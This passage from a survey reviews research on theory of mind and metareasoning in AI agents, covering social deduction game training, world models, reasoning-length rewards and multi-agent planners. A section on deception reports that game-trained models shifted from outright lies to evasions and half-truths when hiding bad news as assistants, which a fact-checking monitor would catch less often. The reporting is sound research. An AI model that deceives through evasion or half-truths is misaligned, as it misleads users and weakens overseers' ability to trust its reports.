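At $q = 0.5$ this is 3 seconds. If B missed the visit in 95% of encounters, it drops to half a second, and A may never learn more than "go south". If slowing down loses almost no time, A has little reason to model B at any value of $q$.

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) describes SymmToM, an environment designed so that such modelling helps agents earn reward. Three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with a few pieces of information. On every turn an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows, which only agents in neighbouring squares can hear. It earns reward by gathering pieces it lacks and by telling others something new. Once it has every piece, it can visit its "recharge base", where it earns a large reward and forgets what the others told it, so the search starts again.

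Every agent can see the whole grid, so it can see two others standing together without hearing what they say. It then has to guess what each of them now knows. All the agents have the same abilities, so none is only a speaker, a listener or an observer.

Some of the agents kept a table of who knows what. The table lists an agent as knowing a piece of information if the agent started with it, has just heard it or knew it a turn ago, unless the agent has just recharged. Conversations out of earshot are harder to track, and a "greedy" version of the table handles them on the assumption that a speaker always says whatever the fewest of its listeners know. The results below are average rewards per agent.

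| Agent | 3 agents, small grid, 3 pieces | 3 agents, small grid, 9 pieces | 4 agents, large grid, 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 15 | 14 |
| General-purpose memory | 39 | 18 | 16 |
| Greedy table of others' knowledge | 37 | 34 | 16 |
| Told what everyone knows | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| Fixed routine | 39 | 58 | 99 |

With nine pieces of information on the small grid, agents with the table of others' knowledge earned almost twice the reward of agents with general-purpose memory. This is good evidence that tracking what others know can help. But the agents with the fixed routine, which keep no such record, beat the fully informed agents in two of the three settings. They go to the centre, recite everything they know in turn, recharge and come back. A high score in SymmToM therefore doesn't require theory of mind.

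Sclar and colleagues also tested trained agents in staged situations that required particular inferences, and the agents mostly failed. They did pass a second-order test about 75% of the time, but the agent without memory passed it 74% of the time, so passing it is poor evidence of second-order theory of mind.

In Melting Pot, the collection of games in which Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds, researchers train agents on a game and then place them among various agents they have never met. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some of these new partners might always cooperate and others might retaliate. Always defecting works well with the first kind and badly with the second, so an agent has to find out which kind it is playing with to do well with both. The games therefore reward an accurate model of how others behave, but the agent may not need to know what they believe.

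### One round of training

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained small language models on three games with hidden teams. One was a version of Werewolf. In another, Undercover, most players share a secret word, two players have a related word, and everyone describes their word without naming it. The models first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. Reinforcement learning then went in rounds:

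1. The program deals 36 games and plays each deal eight times. The model in training takes one seat, frozen copies of its earlier self are its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, plays the other team.
2. The rules of the game decide who won. A win earns a positive reward and a loss a negative one, with a penalty for moves that the program can't read.
3. The program gives the model's moves credit by comparing each game with the other seven from the same deal. This way, the model gets little credit for winning from an easy position.
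4. The program makes moves from better-than-average games more likely and moves from worse-than-average games less likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
5. The next round begins with new deals and, in some designs, new partners.

In step 3, the credit for game $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that game, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight games. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and the model wins two games of the eight. Its moves in the two wins each get a credit of 1.73, and its moves in the six losses each get −0.58. If it wins all eight, every move gets zero and the model learns nothing from that deal.

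This assigns credit crudely, since a foolish accusation also gets 1.73 if the team wins. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer method. A second network estimates after each turn how well the game will end for the speaker, and a turn gets credit roughly according to how much it raised that estimate. If a werewolf falsely claims to be the Seer, a villager who can check identities, and the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the credit goes mainly to that claim.

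The two studies also differ in step 5. He et al. kept the same teammates and opponents throughout their main run. Jiang et al. used one model for every role, so the other players changed whenever the model did, but they never played differently from it.

### World models that include other agents

An agent can win even when it is wrong about the other agents, so winning is a poor training signal for theory of mind. Researchers can add a second objective that scores the agent's predictions of other agents. ToMnet learned from such predictions, but it only observed other agents and did not act among them. An agent that acts can include these predictions in a world model, a learned simulator in which it tries out plans before choosing one.

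An agent sees its partners' actions but not the goals and beliefs behind them, so it has no right answers to learn from. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by first training the agent to infer its own goal and belief from its own actions. The agent checks each inference by testing whether that goal and belief would lead it to act the same way again. It then applies the same inference to its teammates' actions, predicts their next moves, and uses those predictions when it simulates the future, usually 15 steps ahead. If robot A turns north when its own map shows the south side blocked, then on seeing B turn north it would in effect conclude that B's map shows the same.

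This works only if others act roughly as the agent would. Wang and colleagues prove that MetaMind will pick the right goal from a list if

$$\delta < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the candidate goals differ in the behaviour they predict, and $\delta$ measures how much the partner's behaviour differs from the agent's model of it. A robot that turns left at every junction could easily break this condition.

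The researchers tested MetaMind in battles from the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controls each unit and sees only part of the map. In one of the harder battles, MetaMind won 80% of the time, compared with 72% for MARIE, a rival world model that pools the agents' information during training. MARIE did slightly better on four of the 13 maps. When the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run, the gap was much larger, with MetaMind winning about 63% of battles and MARIE about 26%.

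This is good evidence of transfer to new teammates, but it has two limits. First, MetaMind had a little practice to adjust to the new teammates, which had trained on the same game with the same kind of method. Second, the main results measure wins rather than whether the inferred beliefs were right. A "belief" here is a list of numbers that summarises what an agent has observed, and a team can win a battle even if that list captures nothing like B's out-of-date map.

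### Training language models on questions

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answer, to a mathematics problem for example, and rewards the model if the answer is right. Nobody has to mark the reasoning. Theory-of-mind questions also have checkable answers, so the same method should be easy to apply to them.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 900 training questions each from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, the story-generating program by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. A right answer earned 1 point, and the correct format earned another 0.1. The last two columns of the table show tests that the models didn't train on. OpenToM has new stories. The list questions use FANToM's conversations but ask for everyone who knows a fact.

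| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason) | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Every model did much better on the sets it had trained on and hardly improved anywhere else. The model trained on FANToM got better at identifying whether a character held a false belief, but not at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation. Its jump from 27% to 91.5% may exaggerate what it learned, because the training questions have two possible answers. That puts 27% far below chance, and correcting a bias towards one answer would raise the score a great deal.

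The Hi-ToM results are stranger, because the trained model did better on questions that nested beliefs more deeply. After training on questions of orders 1 to 3, it scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those orders and 94% on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. The untrained model did worse as the nesting deepened, as one would expect. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained model had learned a pattern in the templated stories, but they don't identify it. Perhaps the more deeply a question nests beliefs, the more often the answer is wherever the object was before people began to leave. That would also explain why training only on fourth-order questions cut the first-order score from 66% to 35%.

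This result comes from one small model trained on at most a few thousand questions, so it doesn't prove that the method must fail. But Lupu and colleagues found a similar problem with ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ExploreToM's stories, which played Decrypto worse than the untuned Llama. Training on belief questions can therefore leave an agent worse at a task that calls for theory of mind. Tracking beliefs may still help in Decrypto, because training on one narrow kind of text may have damaged other skills the game needs, such as choosing hints.

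### Do games work better?

Games also have results that a program can check, and players have to act on what they infer. According to He and colleagues, two early examples, SPIRAL and MARSHAL, improved language models' reasoning through self-play on games such as a tiny version of poker, and MARSHAL's models also got better at games they hadn't trained on. The games had two players and no hidden teams.

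Each of He and colleagues' own games has four to six players. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's team beat Gemma-3-27B in 360 games of the kinds Qwen3-4B had trained on and 360 games of three kinds it had never practised.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
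| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 rounds | 86% | 45% |

Imitation made the model better only at the games it had practised. Reinforcement learning also helped with new games, until the training went on too long. Jiang and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-4B, report that training it with win-or-lose rewards raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

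*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from the same kind of reward. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because a win depends on luck and other players' mistakes as well as good inferences. The studies also used different models and opponents. Preparation may also have mattered, because He and colleagues' and Jiang and colleagues' models both imitated good play before reinforcement learning.

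Results for the Assassin role in Avalon support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. An evil team that loses the missions can still win if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. When the researchers trained a model on a single role, only the Assassin, whose reward depends heavily on inferring one hidden identity, improved clearly. The trained Assassin also learned to say very little during the missions and save its effort for guessing who Merlin was.

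### Do trained agents read others better?

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct inferences directly. A model read part of a game and named each player's hidden team, and the simulator checked the answer. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, accuracy improved most late in the game, when the model had more votes and claims to work from. This suggests that it learned to use the evidence rather than just how often each role occurs.

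They then trained a whole team with rewards for inferring roles and for moving the group's votes in a useful direction. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to about 70% in Avalon. An experiment with prompts alone suggests that the two rewards belong together because a persuasive villager who suspects the wrong person helps the werewolves. Telling Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others cut its win rate from 21% to 12%, but telling it to work out their roles as well raised it to 34%.

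The simulator knows everyone's true role, but outside a game an agent can rarely check what another agent believed. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't need the answer. The agent guesses its opponent's private information $\hat z$, acts, and sees what happens next. The guess then earns

$$r_{\text{pred}} = \log p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z, \hat z)$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $h_t$ the history, $a_t$ the agent's own action and $z$ its own private information. If the agent guesses that its opponent bets cautiously and the opponent then folds a middling hand, the guess earns more than "reckless" would have. This is inverse planning turned into a training signal. Training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the actions that rely on them.

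The researchers checked whether the guesses affected play by replacing them in the finished agent. They used a bargaining game and a small poker game, in which each opponent had one of three or four styles of play. The table gives average rewards.

| Belief about the opponent's style | Bargaining, first player | Bargaining, second player | Poker, first player | Poker, second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
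| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The agent's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The true style | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The agent is the same in every row, so the differences come from the beliefs it acted on. This is stronger evidence of functional theory of mind than a win rate alone, although choosing from a short list of styles is much easier than working out what someone believes. The reward may also work less well against other models, because during training the model uses itself to predict how the opponent will respond. That is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same model.

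*ToM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without any reward from the game. During training, a partner writes out its reasoning, and the program compresses this into ten lists of numbers taken from inside the model. The agent, which can't see the reasoning, learns to produce ten similar lists from what it has observed. Later, it uses its own lists as a rough estimate of the partner's thoughts before it acts. The researchers expected numbers to work better than words because numbers can represent several explanations of the partner at once, whereas a sentence tends to give only one.

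In Overcooked, ToM2Vec raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An otherwise similar agent that learned to put its partner's reasoning into words scored 97.6, and one that was given the partner's actual plans scored 117.7. Sivakumaran and colleagues also stopped games to ask six-option multiple-choice questions about the partner.

| Question | Untrained | Trained to use words | ToM2Vec |
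|---|---|---|---|
| What does the partner think you are trying to do? | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| What is the partner trying to do? | 53.0% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| What will the partner do next? | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |

Prediction and play therefore improved together, even though the agent received no reward for delivering soup. It still got almost half of the second-order questions wrong. ToM2Vec also helped in other games, but some of those results rest on little data. For example, its success rate in one pursuit game rose from 67% to 100%, measured over only six runs.

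### New games, new opponents and new partners

The 54% that He and colleagues reported on new games is the clearest sign that training on games can transfer to other games, but it came from their best run. A repeat of the same training reached 51% after 60 rounds and fell to 38% by round 180. Ten shorter runs averaged 46%, still above the model's 40% after imitation training. The 54% is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers took it from round 180 of 240, where the model did best on the new games. In a wider tournament of 17 games, the trained model's rating rose, but the improvement came from games with hidden roles. It didn't improve significantly at bluffing games or at simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

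Performance at detecting liars and performance at lying differed against new opponents. The table combines results from games used in training and new games, and the second opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, was not used in training.

| Team and opponent | After imitation | After 180 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority team against Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 61% |
| Majority team against Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden team against Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 74% |
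| Hidden team against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority team kept nearly all of its improvement against the new opponent, while the hidden team kept none. The hidden players had probably learned what Gemma specifically would believe. A model trained against many different opponents might have learned something more general.

Zhang and colleagues' trained villagers beat nine different werewolf models in 72% to 96% of games. It is unclear how much of their strength came from training, because the researchers didn't report how untrained villagers did against the same opponents. *EpiAgent* includes a better comparison. Prompted agents broke the rules in 23% to 55% of poker games, so the researchers also compared rewards in games without violations. In those games, EpiAgent averaged 0.042 as first player, while an agent with the same reinforcement learning but no separate beliefs averaged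 −0.026. However, all of these agents used the same small language model.

ToM2Vec trained only with copies of itself but was tested with the most demanding new partner, the much stronger GPT-5.4. In a cooking game, the pair scored 14 to 21 points more than GPT-5.4 did with the untrained Qwen, depending on the kitchen. With a small Gemma 4 model as the partner, the improvement was 3 to 15 points. These gains show transfer to new partners, though in a familiar game where both cooks can see the whole kitchen.

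He and colleagues tested their trained model against new opponents but not with new teammates, since it controlled every player on its own team. None of these studies of language models included human players, so they don't show whether a trained agent would make a good partner for a person.

### Copying and private codes

Some of what the models learned would help only in games like these. After imitation, 19% of the speeches by He and colleagues' model nearly copied an earlier one. By round 120 of reinforcement learning, 52% did. Majority players repeated their teammates' accusations to line up their votes, occasionally so literally that they repeated their own names. Hidden players copied their opponents to blend in. The copying had mostly faded by round 240, but by then the model was worse at roles in the new games. As spies in Resistance, it won 52 of 60 games at round 180 but only 27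 at round 240, because it often failed to sabotage missions.

Jiang and colleagues faced a related problem. One side always wins Werewolf, so the winners' moves get credit even in a badly played game. The models began to repeat the game's instructions or mix languages. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 screen every turn, gave no reward for turns that failed, and stopped training when too many turns failed. The game's rules alone decided who won, but the training also depended on GPT-5's judgement.

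Agents that learn together can also develop private conventions, as Hanabi agents do. He and colleagues compared their one-seat method with two others. A model that controlled its whole team did as well as the one-seat model on the trained games but won only 47% of the new ones. A model that played both teams reached 43% on the new games before its training collapsed and it produced endless text. The one-seat method may have transferred best because frozen teammates can't learn private conventions, but He and colleagues didn't test for them. Zhang and colleagues' measure of influence has a similar weakness, because many of the players who followed the trained model's lead were copies of it.

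### What kind of deception do the models learn?

Games with hidden teams reward deception, and training made some models better at it. Zhang and colleagues trained a player called the Minion to draw votes away from a hidden werewolf. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 percentage points with one model and by 4 to 17 points with four others.

To see how the deception changed, He and colleagues had another language model label the speeches, without telling it which version had made each one. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22% of speeches after imitation and 40% after 240 rounds. The share containing a statement they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. Other players can check a false claim about a vote against the game record, but an accusation such as "I don't trust Margaret" is hard to disprove.

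The same shift appeared outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Between imitation and round 240, outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. A monitor that only compares statements with the facts would therefore have caught less of the trained model's deception.

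## Can language models learn to manage their own reasoning, and how is that measured?

Social games reward a model for winning, regardless of how long it reasons. Training only on wins therefore gives the model no practice in stopping early, which robot A needs to do when B is one metre away. One remedy is to reduce the reward during training as reasoning gets longer, so that the model scores highest when it reasons only for as long as reasoning helps.

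### Putting a price on reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a reward of this kind from the value of computation. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. If $x$ is a question, $y$ its right answer and $z$ the written reasoning, the reward is

$$R(x, y, z) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

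Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer immediately, and $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that it does so after the reasoning $z$. $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. A simpler reward would give a fixed amount for a correct answer and subtract the same length penalty.

Suppose each reasoning token reduces the reward by 0.01, and the model has a 0.2 probability of answering correctly without reasoning. If 50 tokens of reasoning raise this to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.89. If the same improvement takes 200 tokens, the reward is −0.61. On an easy question, 50 tokens might raise the probability only from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives a reward of −0.40, so the model should have answered immediately.

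This formula differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, it requires the correct answer, so it works only during training. On a new question, the model doesn't calculate it and relies instead on habits that earned reward before. Second, it rewards extra certainty even if the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.41 before the penalty is subtracted.

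Training went in rounds:

1. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. The program scores each one and subtracts the average of the four.
3. It keeps those that beat the average, and can also discard any that led to a wrong answer.
4. The original model learns to imitate what is left, and the resulting model writes the reasoning for the next round.

De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on up to 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the result with STaR, an older method that keeps reasoning of any length if it leads to the right answer.

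| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with a price on length | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a price on length | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, but the 23% and 32% reductions in token use are not. On a separate general-knowledge test, token use fell by 28% to 36%. The reductions were smallest in subjects such as physics and engineering, where problems take several steps to solve.

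A model can save tokens by reasoning less about every question, but metareasoning requires matching effort to difficulty. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore compared how much models wrote on easy questions, which the untrained model got right without reasoning, and on hard ones, which it didn't. The smaller model wrote 50% less on easy questions than on hard ones when trained with the token penalty, and 34% less when trained with STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less with either method. So the penalty taught the smaller model to match its effort to the question better, but it seems only to have made the larger model's reasoning shorter.

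### A planner and an executor

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate agent for the meta-level. This planner reads the problem and writes advice, such as how to break the problem into smaller ones. An executor then uses the problem and the advice to write the solution. Both agents receive a reward when the final answer is right, with adjustments for format. Training alternates between the agents, updating one while the other stays fixed. The reward does not penalize length, so the planner learns which advice helps but not whether it justifies the extra tokens.

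The table gives average percentages correct on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | One agent, trained | One agent, trained to plan first | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |

ReMA has the best average in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. With Qwen, it did worse than the untrained model on four of the seven sets. Nearly all of its advantage comes from solving four more problems in each of two small competition sets, one of 30 problems and one of 40. On a different task, which was to judge which of two answers was better, ReMA with Qwen averaged 70.2%, while a single agent trained to plan first averaged 72.4%.

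Wan and colleagues also let the planner choose whether to split a problem up, rewrite it more simply or give no advice. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to use more elaborate advice on harder problems. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon stopped giving advice, which they attribute to the penalty for badly formatted output. Giving no advice may have been sensible if the planner's advice was rarely good enough to justify risking the penalty.

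In a longer version, the planner and executor take turns, so the planner can react to partial work. This raised scores by about five points on average across the seven sets. But training failed under some limits on the number and length of turns, with the agents repeating themselves or writing nothing.

### Agents that leave the thinking to others

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the turn-taking version of ReMA tends to produce a "lazy" executor, which returns blanks or copies the planner's words. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's access to that agent's contribution and recorded how much the next step changed. During training, the executor's influence fell almost to zero, and the planner came to handle the whole problem itself. On one set of 500 problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training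 and 74.4% after.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the moves in the short one three times as strongly. Blank replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training reinforces them too.

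This can't be the whole explanation, because the same division also penalizes the moves in a short failed conversation three times as heavily. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures get a lighter penalty, but their formula implies the opposite. Their experiments are better evidence that the division matters. When they put it back into their improved system, scores fell by 1.6 to 7.5 points on all four problem sets they tried.

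The improved system, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds two rewards. The first is for steps that influence what comes next, with the influence averaged over similar steps in other conversations so that a lucky phrasing counts for less. The second is for restarts, in which the executor discards its earlier work and begins again. It earns this reward if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

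| Average on seven sets of problems | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Wan and colleagues found that ReMA does better than a single trained agent, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with the same 7-billion-parameter model. ReMA's average was similar in the two studies (53.1 and then 52.0), while the single agent's rose from 50.5 to 55.1, probably because Zhang and colleagues used different training problems and a different learning algorithm. A weak single-agent comparison can easily make a second agent look useful.

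### Persist, refine or concede

In ReMA, one agent directs the other. Yang and Thomason (2026), in *Learning to Deliberate*, instead trained agents of equal standing to decide how to respond to each other's answers. By default, three agents deliberate for three rounds:

1. Each agent answers the problem and reports its confidence, how many steps it took and what kinds of operation it used.
2. The same language model, prompted as a critic, judges whether each answer is correct.
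3. A small neural network for each agent reads these summaries for the whole group. It then chooses to persist with the agent's answer, refine it, or concede and adopt another agent's.

Training adjusts the small network using two rewards. An agent earns 1 if its own answer changes from wrong to right, and loses 1 if it changes from right to wrong. It also earns 1 if the group's final answer is right but would have been wrong without that agent, and loses 1 in the opposite case. So an agent earns 2 if it switches from a wrong answer to another agent's right one and this switch makes the group's final answer right.

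These rewards are noisy, because refining asks the language model for a new answer, which may be better or worse. Yang and Thomason therefore train on the ranking of the three actions in each situation and ignore how much their rewards differ. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average score of 55.4% across six benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, compared with 54.4% for a common method that uses the size of those differences.

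In a 2025 preprint, Yang and Thomason report a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points over other methods. Their detailed results show a gain of 3.4 points over the strongest of these, an ordinary debate in which agents read each other's answers and try again. The gain is 4.2 points over the average of the six other multi-agent methods. The trained agents also used 30% fewer tokens than the agents in the ordinary debate.

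Agents persisted in 19% of their decisions before reinforcement learning and 79% afterwards. Yang and Thomason interpret this as better self-assessment, but the agents may have learned only that changing an answer seldom helps. Comparing how often agents persist when they are right and when they are wrong would distinguish these explanations. If every agent always persisted, the method would amount to a vote over independent answers. A simple vote averaged only 49.1%, so the decisions to refine or concede probably did some good, which is some indirect evidence for self-assessment.

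### Choosing what to commission on a fixed budget

A model may already have useful information about its own reasoning and fail to use it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and Wang (2026) had a model estimate its chance of success before and after solving a problem. A separate program used these estimates to decide whether to accept the answer, try again or combine several attempts. This substantially improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results without retraining.

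The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking*, which researchers at Meta presented in September 2026, extends this to long projects. A controller commissions work from other copies of the model, called workers, and decides what each one sees. Suppose the workers have nearly proved a theorem, but one step is doubtful. The controller then goes through four stages:

1. It updates a short summary of progress, noting the doubtful step.
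2. It lists possible next tasks, such as checking that step or starting a different proof. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't rule out expensive ideas too soon.
3. It weighs the options against the budget and picks one.
4. It writes the instructions and chooses which earlier results to pass on, or stops and submits an answer.

The controller follows prompts and has no special training. The budget was 1,200 model calls for rebuilding programs and 100 for the other tasks, including both the controller's calls and the workers'. The comparison agent had the same workers and budget, but chose each action in a single call after reading the full history. The table shows that agent's scores first, then the four-stage controller's.

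| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The controller did better in all twelve comparisons, though several of the gaps are small. It also made more calls. With GPT-5.5 on the programming task, the comparison agent stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the controller used most or all of its own. The controller scored 7.8 points higher with roughly five times as many calls. This shows that it can use a large budget well, but not that it gets more from each call.

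The extra deliberation could lower scores when the budget was small. With only 400 calls to rebuild a program, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% with the simpler agent. The controller also did worse on chess problems, where a preliminary look at the records suggests that it kept reconsidering correct answers.

### Google DeepMind's framework

All of these studies measure success mainly by the final answer. A mathematics test gives the same mark to a model that knew its answer was right and to one that guessed correctly, so the mark is little direct evidence of metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes testing metacognition separately. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, including metacognition and social cognition, and places theory of mind under social cognition. Its account of metacognition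 has three parts, which robot A can illustrate.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | One's own limits, memory, ways of learning and habits | A's records show that its planner does badly in crowds |
| Monitoring | Confidence, progress in learning, noticing errors, and where information came from | A registers that it has just predicted B's move wrongly |
| Control | Correcting errors and choosing how to learn | A stops predicting and slows down to watch |

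Under this proposal, AI systems would take private tests that they can't have seen in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests with the same tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

According to Burnell and colleagues, good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge, but metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are poorly covered. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) added executive functions such as planning to the list of gaps and announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, concludes that the extent of metacognitive abilities in language models "remains unclear".

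The framework covers only part of metareasoning. It treats speed separately from the ten faculties, so a system could score well on metacognition and still think for far too long. It also tests a whole system, including any software around the model, so a high score for a system such as Cao and colleagues' wouldn't show how much of the control came from the model.

### Five things to measure in a single agent

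A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone isn't enough to guide reasoning. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because its confidence is the same for every answer, it can't be used to choose which answers to check again.

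*Thinking Before Thinking* measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ratings would score 0.5. On Olympiad proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own proofs scored 0.55, while the controller's verdicts on the same kind of work scored 0.88. With GPT-5.5 on long chains of reasoning, the two scores were almost equal.

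Detecting errors matters only if it changes what the agent submits. The same paper splits success into two factors:

$$P(\text{submits a right answer}) = P(\text{finds one}) \times P(\text{submits it} \mid \text{finds one})$$

An agent that finds a right answer in 80% of runs and submits it in 90% of those succeeds 72% of the time. If an agent often fails to submit the right answers it finds, more attempts won't help much, and it needs to get better at judging its own work. The controller usually increased how often the agent found a right answer, but it didn't consistently get better at choosing among its final candidates.

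Accuracy per unit of computation is harder to put into one number. In De Sabbata and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8% with no reasoning, so its accuracy per reasoning token was infinite. A curve of accuracy at several computation budgets is more informative, but the budgets would have to include all the computation. Counting written tokens can miss some of it, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's thinking.

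De Sabbata and colleagues' division of questions into easy and hard is a good start for testing whether a model matches effort to difficulty. But some hard questions are beyond the model however long it thinks, and it should give up on those early. A better test would have three groups: questions that need no reasoning, questions where reasoning helps, and questions the model can't answer even with reasoning. An agent that manages its reasoning well should reason most on the questions where it helps.

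Asking for help has a similar optimum. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking a reliable expert deducts 0.2 points, an agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.8. A test could measure the regret from asking too often or too rarely. SOTOPIA-TOM, the workplace benchmark, scores agents' requests for information but doesn't set a deduction for each question, so it can't show whether an agent asks only when asking raises its expected score.

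### What would measure metareasoning in a group?

A team can waste effort even when each member manages its own reasoning well, as when two robots run the same check. A test of a team would therefore need measures that single-agent tests lack.

| Question | Possible measure | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents duplicate effort? | How much worse the team does without one agent's work, compared with the price of that work | Yang and Thomason use the first half as a training reward |
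| Did the right agent stop first? | Regret compared with the best joint rule for stopping | Carlin and Zilberstein calculated such rules for two simulated rovers |
| Did agents waste messages? | How much the receiver's next step changes without the message | Zhang and colleagues measure influence this way |

Removing an agent's work and measuring the effect is a better test of duplication than counting similar answers, because repetition can be useful. In Yang and Thomason's results, voting over several answers raised the average from 45.2% to 49.1%. When two agents solve the same problem independently, the effort is wasted only if the benefit of the second solution doesn't justify the resources used to produce it.

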